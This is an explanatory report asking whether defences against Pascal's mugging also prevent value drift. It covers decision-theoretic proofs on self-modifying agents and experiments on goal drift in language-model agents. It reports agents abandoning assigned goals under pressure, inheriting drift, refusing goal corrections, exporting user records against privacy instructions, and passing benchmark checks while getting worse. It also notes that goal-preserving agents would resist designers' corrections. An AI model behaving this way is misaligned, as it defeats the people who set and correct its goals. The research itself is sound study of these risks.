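# Does defending an agent against Pascal's mugging also guard it against value drift?

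## Pascal's mugging and value drift explained

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. If an agent weighs each outcome by its probability, a tiny chance of an enormous but finite payoff can outweigh everything else at stake. Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in the goals an agent acts on, away from the ones it started with. Either problem could lead an agent with a good goal to serve it badly. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several defences against Pascal's mugging, and the question is whether any of them also protects an agent against value drift.

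### Expected utility and the mugger's offer

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay on the problem, gives the example of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1 and refusing it is worth 0, so the agent takes the bet. Over many tosses its average gain approaches $1 a toss, which is a large part of the rule's appeal.

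In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a case where the rule seems to go badly wrong. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of lives is so large that multiplying it by any probability a person could write out still gives an expected loss of life that far outweighs five dollars.

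The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God the better bet however unlikely God is. One old reply is that possible gods cancel out, because for each one who rewards belief there is another who punishes it, and the infinities on both sides are the same size. Finite payoffs cancel only if the two sides balance exactly. The stranger might kill the people only if paid, but Yudkowsky argues that any difference left between this possibility and the original threat, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would swamp the rest of the calculation. He posed this as a problem of AI design. A person would dismiss the threat, but a program that only carries out the calculation has no separate common sense to overrule the answer.

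Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the case as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), with a reward in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he is honest at about one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the promised sum, the less he believes the man can pay it. The mugger then claims he can deliver any finite amount of utility, and asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep *any* promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100, so he hands over the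 wallet.

The order of the questions matters because once Pascal has committed to a probability that does not depend on the size of the promise, some finite promise will always be large enough to outweigh the low probability. Bostrom's Pascal has also accepted that his utility has no upper limit and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reworks the deal with different numbers. The agent gives the mugger a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of keeping his word, the mugger offers 100 quadrillion units of value tomorrow, and the price is 20 units now:

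(1 ÷ 1 quadrillion) × 100 quadrillion − 20 = 100 − 20 = 80

Refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays. Doubting the mugger more does not solve the problem. If the agent cuts the probability tenfold, the expected payout falls to 10, less than the 20 it would hand over, and it refuses. But the mugger can then multiply the promise by ten, which makes paying worth 80 again. The argument from long-run averages, which worked for the coin, doesn't help either. An agent that paid a billion such muggers would lose 20 billion units and have about one chance in a million of collecting even once.

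### When the sum has no value

A deeper problem arises even without a mugger. A common way to make Occam's razor precise, Solomonoff induction, gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Suppose the stranger's whole story takes 1,000 bits. Its probability is then about 1 in 10 to the power 301, which is tiny, but multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives still gives an enormous number. A fifth arrow would add only a few bits to the program, so the probability would fall by a modest factor while the number of lives would grow vastly more. Short programs can specify gigantic numbers, so payoffs can grow much faster than the probabilities of simple hypotheses shrink.

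Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that this sum does not converge if utility has no limit. The agent in the proof considers every computable rule that its environment might follow and that fits the evidence so far, and it gives each rule a positive probability. The probabilities may fall along the list of rules, but no faster than some computable function. The largest number that any of the first *n* programs on the list would output, however, exceeds every computable function of *n* infinitely often. This quantity is related to the "busy beaver" numbers in computer science. If utility has no limit, infinitely many hypotheses therefore carry a payoff larger than one divided by their probability. Each of them adds a term of size 1 or more, so the sum cannot converge.

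For example, if hypothesis *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and payoff 2ⁿ, every term in the expected-value sum equals 1, and the running total grows without limit. If the payoffs alternate between gains and losses, the total alternates between 1 and 0. An agent comparing two acts whose sums behave like this cannot pick the larger, because neither sum settles on a finite value. In the original mugging, the calculation does give an answer, though a strange one.

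A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over many rounds and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. If that utility is unbounded both above and below, in a way a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc listed several assumptions that one could give up to avoid this, including the huge space of hypotheses, and thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution. The 2007 result established that, for computable utility functions, expected utility converges if and only if the function is bounded.

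### Which changes of goal count as drift

Pascal's mugging distorts how an agent pursues its goal, whereas value drift changes the goal itself. *Value Drift*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, applies the term to both people and AI systems. It covers new values as well as cases where a system interprets an old goal differently.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, uses "motivation drift" for an actual change of preference, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. People who spend years pursuing money for what it buys can also come to pursue it for its own sake. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsification" for the same change in AI systems, where a system adopts as a permanent objective something that was only a means. This report counts both kinds of change as drift.

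"Representation drift", in Herd and colleagues' scheme, is harder to classify. The wording of the goal stays the same while the concepts in it shift. Someone committed to protecting pets might decide that cows are pets too, and would then behave quite differently under the same stated commitment. This counts as drift when it changes what the goal favours and nobody intended the change. Wireheading, where an agent edits its own motivations or perceptions to make its goals easier to satisfy, does not count because it is deliberate, though it may be just as dangerous.

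Learning new facts is not drift. An agent that wants to deliver a parcel and discovers that a bridge has closed will take another road, but its goal is the same. A workable test is whether the agent's original goal, given the new facts, would recommend the new behaviour. If so, the agent has learned something; otherwise, its goal has changed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, draw a similar line for machine learning. A standard learning algorithm changes its response to a given situation as it gains experience, but a single fixed rule still determines its next action from its whole history, so they do not count this as self-modification. They use that term for changes to the rule itself, including building a successor.

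Value drift is an unintended change in an agent's goals, and comparing the new goals with the original ones does not settle whether the change is bad. *Value Drift Threat Models*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical chain of AI systems, each building the next, in which care for humans gradually disappears because each successor understands it a little differently. An AI that noticed the change might regard it as moral progress, much as people now regard the rejection of slavery.

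Approximation error is different from value drift. It is the gap between what an agent computes or does and what exact optimisation of its goal would give. Any agent with limited time and memory has some, because it stops searching early, rounds, or estimates from a sample. A chess program that misses a winning move has made such an error, but its goal is still to win. Approximation error can lead to drift when it causes the agent to choose its own future decision rule badly.

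### Why an agent would guard its goals

There is a well-known reason to expect capable agents to resist drift, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) illustrated in *AGI-08 Talk* with a chess-playing robot. The robot ranks possible acts by how much they further its present goal of playing good chess. Changing that goal would redirect everything it did afterwards and lead to less good chess, so the robot rejects the change. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would even object to a change that had it play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess.

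Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. For instance, an agent might take on a taste for retaliation so that others would believe its threats. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that an agent under duress, such as a very poor one, might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. In these cases the agent chooses the new goal because it serves the old one, so the change is not drift either.

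Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem and found the conditions it needs. They imagine a chess agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns the top score. If the agent rates futures by whatever utility function it will hold at the time, it should use the bug, but if it rates them by its current function, it foresees that it would neglect chess and leaves the bug alone. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and judges the results by its current goals.

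Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that rationality requires this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent which drops its goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the example of Marian, a painter who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, since she still wants the wall blue then. This seems right for an agent built to score the whole future by its present goal, but it leaves open whether every rational agent must be built that way. One of the paper's authors said in the same discussion that an AI might well keep its goals for other reasons.

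Even on the most favourable reading, the argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goals but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that always takes the best available action. Omohundro warned that a self-improvement which "subtly changes its goals" could spoil an agent's entire future. Suppose a rewrite would make an agent 2% more effective but would also change its goal enough to lose 3% of what it originally valued. An agent that calculates exactly would reject the rewrite, but a slightly careless one would miss the loss, accept the rewrite, and ​judge the next one by its altered goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove that losses of this general kind can grow exponentially even when the error in each choice stays small.

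### Three defences, and two kinds of discounting

Bounded utility sets fixed limits on how good or bad any outcome can be, so a mugger cannot make up for a low enough probability by promising more. The leverage penalty lowers the prior probability of any hypothesis on which one agent affects N others, roughly in proportion to 1/N, so a promise becomes less believable about as fast as it grows. Probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions, so the mugger's offer adds nothing to the expected utility calculation.

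Probability discounting, which some philosophers call Nicolausian discounting, is easy to confuse with time discounting. Time discounting multiplies the weight of future value by a factor γ (gamma), below 1, for each step of delay. It is standard in mathematical models of self-modifying agents, but it does very little against a mugger. In the worked case, the mugger pays tomorrow, so with γ at 0.9 a day the expected payoff falls from 100 to 90 and the agent still comes out 70 ahead. The same γ reduces the weight of a certain reward fifty days away to about half of one per cent, while probability discounting leaves it unchanged.

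Pascal's mugging depends on one huge term in an expected-value sum, so a defence only has to cap, shrink or delete that term. In the worked case, removing the mugger's 100 quadrillion units turns paying him from a gain of 80 into a loss of 20. Value drift builds up through many small errors, so there is no single large term to remove. If an agent rewrote itself a thousand times, and each rewrite lost 0.1% of the remaining value as judged by its original goal, about 37% would be left.

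## How small errors build up into value drift

By assumption, each of the thousand rewrites in that example lost 0.1% of the agent's value. The kind of error an agent makes determines whether it would accept such rewrites and how quickly the losses would build up. An agent that makes no errors provides a baseline.

### An agent that makes no errors

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent chooses two things at each time step: an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives a choice for every possible history of actions and observations. The agent modifies itself when it picks a policy other than its present one. The model also covers changes of goal, because a new utility function would lead the agent to follow a new policy. Conversely, one can redescribe any change of policy as a change of goal, because for every policy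 there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility only to following it.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In general, the maximum total is 1/(1−γ).

The theorem assumes that an agent has foresight, judges results by its original goal, and starts with the best possible policy. Every later policy then does as well by that goal as the first would have done in its place. If the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some observation, that successor has a lower expected value than the original policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An agent that always takes the best option will reject it, so the successor it chooses is also optimal. The same argument applies at each later step.

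*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result, for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their agent can break ties in any way and still lose nothing. An agent that predicts its future as if it will keep its current policy sees no difference between possible rewrites of itself, so it might damage itself by accident.

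An agent that preserves its goals in this way would also protect a goal that its designers had got wrong, and it would resist their attempts to correct it. If its designers wanted it to learn its values over time, it might rewrite itself to stop learning.

### An agent that makes small errors

Tětek and colleagues keep this model but drop the assumption that the agent always chooses the best option. Their agent is an ε-optimizer, which means the expected value of its choice is always within ε of the best available. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the agent gives up at most 0.01 out of a possible 100.

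Their Theorem 7 limits how much an agent that starts out like this can lose by step t. It compares the policy in charge at step t with the original policy, put in the same situation, and counts all the value each would earn from then on. The average shortfall is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

To prove this, suppose the policy in charge at step t will lose an amount δ from that point on. The first agent weights everything from step t onwards by γ^(t−1), so it counts the loss as γ^(t−1) × δ. Its choice loses at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). The other term in the formula is the total value that could be lost. When ε is 0, the shortfall is 0 at every step, which is the earlier result for perfect agents.

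With ε at 0.01, the formula gives these limits:

| Step | Largest loss at γ = 0.99 (out of 100) | Largest loss at γ = 0.9 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 31 | 0.014 | 0.24 |
| 67 | 0.019 | 10 |
| 101 | 0.027 | 10 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 801 | 31 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 | 10 |

At γ = 0.99 the limit doubles about every 69 steps, and at γ = 0.9 every six or seven. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can therefore lose everything sooner.

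Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the limit. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and it follows a fixed series of policies, one per step. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the first 917 policies choose the action worth 1 and all later policies choose the other, so the agent earns nothing after step 917. Measured from step 1, the lost value is about 0.0099, just within the permitted 0.01.

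In this example, the expected loss in the table grows exponentially because a fixed failure is getting closer, not because the agent's behaviour is gradually getting worse. At step 848 the agent has not yet made a bad move, but the expected loss is already about half of everything because the collapse is only 70 steps away.

But a gradual decline can fit within the same limit. Suppose an agent loses 0.00005 of value at its first step, and the loss grows by 0.5% per step. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total loss stays below 0.01, but after about 2,000 steps the agent earns nothing. This is much closer to value drift in the ordinary sense, and the first agent would accept it just as readily as the sudden collapse, based on the same calculations.

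### Why the agent's calculations show nothing wrong

The loss never exceeds ε as the first agent measures it. At step 918, all the remaining value is at stake, which is 100 units counted from that step. The first agent, at step 1, multiplies those units by 0.99^917, or about 0.0001, so it counts losing all of them as a loss of about 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of that size has no reason to prevent the loss.

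Tětek and colleagues accept that nothing has gone wrong if people care only about discounted value. The problem arises when people want the agent to do well in the long run and have introduced discounting only for convenience, perhaps because planning over the distant future takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues expect this to be the usual reason for discounting.

A later version of the agent may not notice the problem, even though the collapse is close by step 900 and no longer heavily discounted. By then the agent is following whatever policy its predecessors chose, and the guarantee applied only to the first choice. In the constructed example, the agent at step 900 switches to the next policy in the series.

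An agent that cannot modify itself does better in this comparison because Tětek and colleagues assume it is within ε of the best choice in every situation it reaches. Its loss from step 900 onwards, counted afresh from that step, is therefore still at most ε. The advantage depends on that assumption, since a fixed policy written from the start to collapse at step 918 would do just as badly as an agent that modifies itself.

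Tětek and colleagues argue that knowing about its own errors would not necessarily help the agent, because any reasoning about them would be subject to the same error of up to ε. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Errors that stay the same size

Tětek and colleagues also examined agents that choose perfectly but have mistaken knowledge. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, and its discount factor is γ, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in utility, however long it runs and however often it modifies itself. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

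The factor of 2 arises because the agent can overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It might take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 a step, which adds up to 2 over its lifetime. A perfect optimiser judges every possible successor by the same slightly mistaken standard and never accepts one that does worse by that standard, so the original error and the resulting loss don't grow as one successor replaces another.

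A loss that stays constant can still be very large. If the agent's probabilities for its next observation are off by up to 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the upper limit on its loss is 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues show how losses can get near this size with an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step until a failure occurs, and nothing afterwards. One action never causes the failure and the other has a 2% chance of causing it, but the agent believes both have a 1% chance. If it always takes the risky action, it can expect to get only about a third of the available value.

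Discounting at the wrong rate can do just as much harm. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives the first seven steps about 52% of the total weight, so it prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. If the correct γ is 0.99, this choice loses about 86% of the total possible value.

An agent may have all of these faults at once. The limit on its total loss is then the sum of the separate limits, and only the part from imperfect choice grows over time. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the limit for the belief error from 99.5% of the available value to about 17%, but it also means the agent could lose everything through imperfect choice by step 67 instead of step 918.

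### How far the theorem reaches

These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues say they do not expect every such agent to perform this badly. Theorem 7 rules out a guarantee that the loss will stay small, but it does not give the probability that a real agent would reach the limit. An agent whose errors fell at random would need a separate analysis. Tětek and colleagues suspect that the loss would grow similarly under many realistic models of error, but they did not prove it. The limit is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the loss can be much larger in some cases, including ones the agent considers rare.

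The agent in the model can switch to any policy at any step, and nobody outside can correct it. An agent with more limited powers of self-modification could lose no more than this one, and might lose far less. However, Tětek and colleagues point out that small powers could add up to nearly unlimited ones over enough time. The model also treats self-modification as a separate act with no direct effect on the world, whereas a real system might change itself by influencing its operators or by helping to build a later system.

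Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, so the agent's total utility can never exceed 1/(1−γ). This means the agent in Theorem 7 has bounded utility, but its losses can still grow until nothing is left.

Later work has not removed these conditions. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describes the formal studies of self-modification as conditional on their assumptions. It leaves the question of whether behavioural requirements survive many rounds of revision to future long-term research.

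### Losses without time discounting

Theorem 7 depends on time discounting. If γ were 1, the weight γ^(t−1) would never shrink, and a loss at step 918 would count as much as a loss at step 1. An agent can also lose value in ways that don't depend on discounting.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes updates to itself and an automatic check that accepts an update only if it raises a benchmark score. The benchmark has a time limit for each task. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first version of the system solves all of them, but too slowly. Its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. Each update then makes the system fast enough at one task but causes it to fail another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. The check accepted every update because each one raised the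 measured score.

This failure has the same structure as the one in Theorem 7, though neither paper draws the comparison. In both cases, the test for accepting a change gives little or no weight to the resulting loss, which falls in the distant future for Tětek and colleagues and beyond the time limit for Moser and colleagues. The benchmark stays the same throughout, so the stated goal does not drift, but the system gets worse at serving the goal that the benchmark stood for.

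Requiring a proof before each change may not help if the proof covers the wrong property. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that modifies itself only when it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. Such a change might improve the agent's fit to the data it has but also let it adopt such a wide range of rules that it can no longer learn reliably from new data.

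### Copying errors

A simpler model leaves out choice. Suppose one part of an agent's goal is a number, such as the weight it gives to human welfare, and each successor copies the number from its predecessor with a small error. If every error is in the same direction and of size *b*, the total error after *n* copies is *n* × *b*. If the errors are independent, equally likely to go up or down, and typically of size *s*, many cancel. Their variances add to *n* × *s*², so the typical total error is *s* × √*n*.

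Over a long chain of copies, biased errors can shift a weight far more than random ones. If the weight starts at 1 and each of 10,000 copies adds an error of 0.0001, biased errors could reduce it to 0, while random errors would typically shift it by about 0.01.

Rounding in computer arithmetic is a well-studied example of both patterns. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (El arar, 2024) explains that the worst-case error in a calculation of length *n* grows in proportion to *n*. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct, and the error can then often be proved to grow no faster than √*n*. However, real hardware has a limited number of random bits for each rounding, and El arar shows that this leaves a bias that disappears only as the number of bits grows without limit. *Error Analysis of Sum-Product Algorithms under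 Stochastic Rounding* (2024) discusses how to separate an algorithm's total error into a random part and a drift part, so that each can be studied on its own.

A small bias matters more in a long chain of copies than in a short one. If each copy adds a bias *b* and a random error of typical size *s*, the accumulated bias overtakes the typical accumulated random error once the number of copies *n* exceeds (*s*/*b*)². If the bias is only 1% of the typical random error, this happens after 10,000 copies.

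There is some reason to expect a bias in a chain of AI systems that build their own successors. *Value Drift Threat Models* argues that the environment rewards tool building and the pursuit of power in every generation, so these traits would survive imperfect copying. Once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them would reliably push them towards caring about humans. The argument is informal, and the post does not measure how strong the bias might be.

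The copying model also shows that the constant limit for utility errors, a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ) for a perfect optimiser, holds only if the optimiser passes on the same mistaken utility function exactly. If each handover instead adds a new error of 0.0001 in the same direction, the total error after 100 handovers is 0.01, which with γ at 0.99 allows a loss of 2 out of 100. After 5,000 handovers the total error is 0.5, which allows a loss of all 100. With random errors, it would take about 10,000 handovers for the utility of a typical outcome to be off by 0.01. These figures combine the two models and do not appear in either literature.

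The errors might also shrink over time. Goertzel (2020), in *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers an agent whose goal includes improving that same goal while keeping to its original spirit. Small errors could compound with each revision, but successive goals could also become increasingly similar, as successive drawings of a fractal do. If the first change had a size of 0.1 and each later change were half as large as the one before, the total change would never exceed 0.2. Goertzel's mathematical argument for convergence is only a sketch, and it would apply to goals already revised many times. For a system that starts with human-like goals, Goertzel found no reason to rule out radical drift before the goals converge.

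### A small risk at every step

In the last model the agent keeps its goal perfectly until something goes wrong, and then loses it completely. Suppose that each step carries a chance q of losing the goal, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting through one step is 1−q, and the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1−q)^*n*, so the chance of losing the goal somewhere along the way is

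1 − (1−q)^*n*

If q is 0.1%, the risk is about 10% after 100 steps, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, q would have to be about 0.001%.

An agent with a 0.1% chance of losing all its value at each rewrite has the same expected value as one that loses 0.1% of its remaining value each time. After 1,000 rewrites, the agent with steady losses certainly has about 37% of its original value left, while the other has about a 37% chance of having kept all of it. That loss would be sudden in any single agent, but would look gradual across a large number of them.

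The formula assumes that the risk q is the same at every step and that the steps are independent. If q began at 1% and fell tenfold with each step, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. The risk would also build up more slowly if most failures came from a single hidden flaw, because an agent that had survived the first few steps would probably not have the flaw.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested whether AI agents fail at long tasks in this way, using results from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 59 minutes. The constant-risk formula predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19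 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

Later results are mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell geometrically with length, as the formula predicts. The fall was steepest on a task where one wrong edit spoils every later step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that some models do worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. The average over all ten models fell more slowly than the formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5%, but an average over strong and weak models would do so even if each model followed the formula exactly.

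Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that plotting success against task length cannot establish this. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the longer tasks that an agent completes will tend to be the safer ones, so the risk will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one set of METR's data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, though in a newer set the result depended on how METR obtained the human completion times. The finding also assumes things the data cannot confirm, such as that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

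All of these studies count failed tasks. An agent can fail a task while still pursuing the right goal, or complete one after its goal has begun to change, so these counts don't provide an estimate of q for losing a goal.

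## Goal drift measured in AI agents

In other experiments, researchers give an AI agent a goal and record whether its later actions still serve it. The agents are language models (programs trained to produce text) with tools that let them act. Researchers state the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text the model reads. Everything after that, including the agent's own earlier messages, also becomes part of the context, the text the model takes into account when choosing its next action.

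### Holding on to a goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike and colleagues had four models play a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks suited that goal and others suited a competing one, such as profit, but none suited both. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never a direct order to change its goal. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

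When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Most of the drift disappeared when two extra sentences told the agent to spend its whole budget on the assigned goal and ignore the other.

A harder version told the agent to pursue profit for a while, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. This tested for early signs of intrinsification, where a means becomes a permanent objective. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even after profit phases of 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks left over from those phases. The other models also did worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

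*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, with ten runs each and a strongly worded prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

### Imitation, unclear instructions and trained values

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift that followed a profit phase. Replacing the profit phase with a long filler message mostly produced much less drift, which is evidence against the explanation that the system prompt had simply become too distant. To test for imitation, they replaced the agent's past replies with random text. Agents did worse when the context held more of these examples, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do worst. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so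 they call the evidence suggestive. Finally, they had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continue runs the other had begun. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more, but a large gap between them remained.

A takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues provides stronger evidence for imitation. GPT-4o mini traded for 30 quarters under pressure and drifted from its assigned goal. Another model then took over for ten quarters, with the whole history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted on their own, but they continued GPT-4o mini's drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the assigned goal. The experiment shows that models can inherit drift, but it can't show how often they would, because every takeover began from the same GPT-4o mini run.

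A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched. The models that kept buying profitable stocks had not drifted from their original goal, but they had failed to adopt a correction to it. Continuing a pattern may therefore protect a goal in some settings and undermine it in others.

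Some of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled after a takeover when the prompt did not specify that its budget included stocks it already held, but it followed the goal consistently once the prompt included this detail. General obedience was a poor predictor of drift. When Menon and colleagues gave the models a system prompt and a user message with opposite goals, Qwen3-235B ranked third at following the system prompt, although it was among the models most prone to drift.

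Values from training also affect goal drift. Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, for example in an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in coding tasks that set utility against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. The system prompt favoured one value, and in half of the conditions comments in the code argued for the other. Three models each completed ten runs of 12 tasks in every condition.

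In the privacy experiments, one version of the instructions told the agent to export user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini obeyed when the code contained no opposing comments, but almost always disobeyed when comments favoured privacy. It almost never broke an instruction to protect privacy, even when comments opposed it. Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry. In the efficiency experiment, GPT-5 mini initially followed its instructions, but by the ninth task it violated them in every run, each time in favour of security. Haiku 4.5, however, barely drifted in the efficiency experiment, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, exporting raw records that it had instructions to anonymise.

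The comments may have worked partly because some of them read like orders. The most severe one cited outside auditors and required anonymised output with immediate effect. An agent could reasonably have taken this for a newer company policy. Saebo and colleagues say their analysis of causes is limited.

### Limited targets that turn into maximisation

Agents can also drift when nobody argues for another goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models on simple control tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In one task the agent had to hold a quantity near a target while random changes disturbed it, much as a body regulates its temperature. At every step the agent saw the current level and a reward that fell if the level was too low or too high. Both models largely succeeded with a single quantity. With two independent quantities, they often began well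 and then pushed one of them far past its target. One model consumed more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes an agent stopped correcting the other quantity.

In a related task, the agent collected two resources, with a cap on the total it could take per step. More of either resource was always better, but each extra unit was worth less than the last, so the best plan was to balance the two. If *x* units of a resource are worth √*x*, for instance, eight units of one resource are worth about 2.8, while four units of each are worth 4. Both models often collected one resource and ignored the other. A hint about balancing helped a lot, but some trials still failed after a good start. Failures were milder in the remaining task, harvesting a renewable resource, where one model took too much and the other too little.

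In the two-quantity task, the reward was highest at the target, so an agent that maximised the reward would have stopped there. The agents failed because they stopped following the objective, not because the objective was flawed. A limit written into a goal has no effect once the agent stops acting on that goal.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several causes of the failures in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the experiments. The models may imitate their own recent actions, fall back on a habit of maximising learned in training, or have trouble representing two objectives at once. Long repetition might also shift a model's internal state. These are hypotheses, and the experiments do not show which are correct. Running out of context is an unlikely cause, because the failures began when the context window was far from full.

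Each failing trial went wrong at a different step, and once an agent had begun to maximise, it usually did not recover. Pihlakas and colleagues therefore recommend reading individual runs. If one run maximises the first quantity and another maximises the second, their average looks balanced.

### Agents that edit their values and memories

Unlike the agents described so far, the one in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) could change its own instructions. Claude Opus 5 worked on a program for a contest problem over 15 sessions, starting each from the code saved in the last. At the start of every session, it read a file with a short statement of values. The "openness" statement was an instruction to prefer bold changes, and the "conservation" statement was an instruction to reuse proven methods. Two other statements covered self-enhancement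 and self-transcendence. Of the two controls, one used unrelated text and the other used a sentence saying that the agent had no values.

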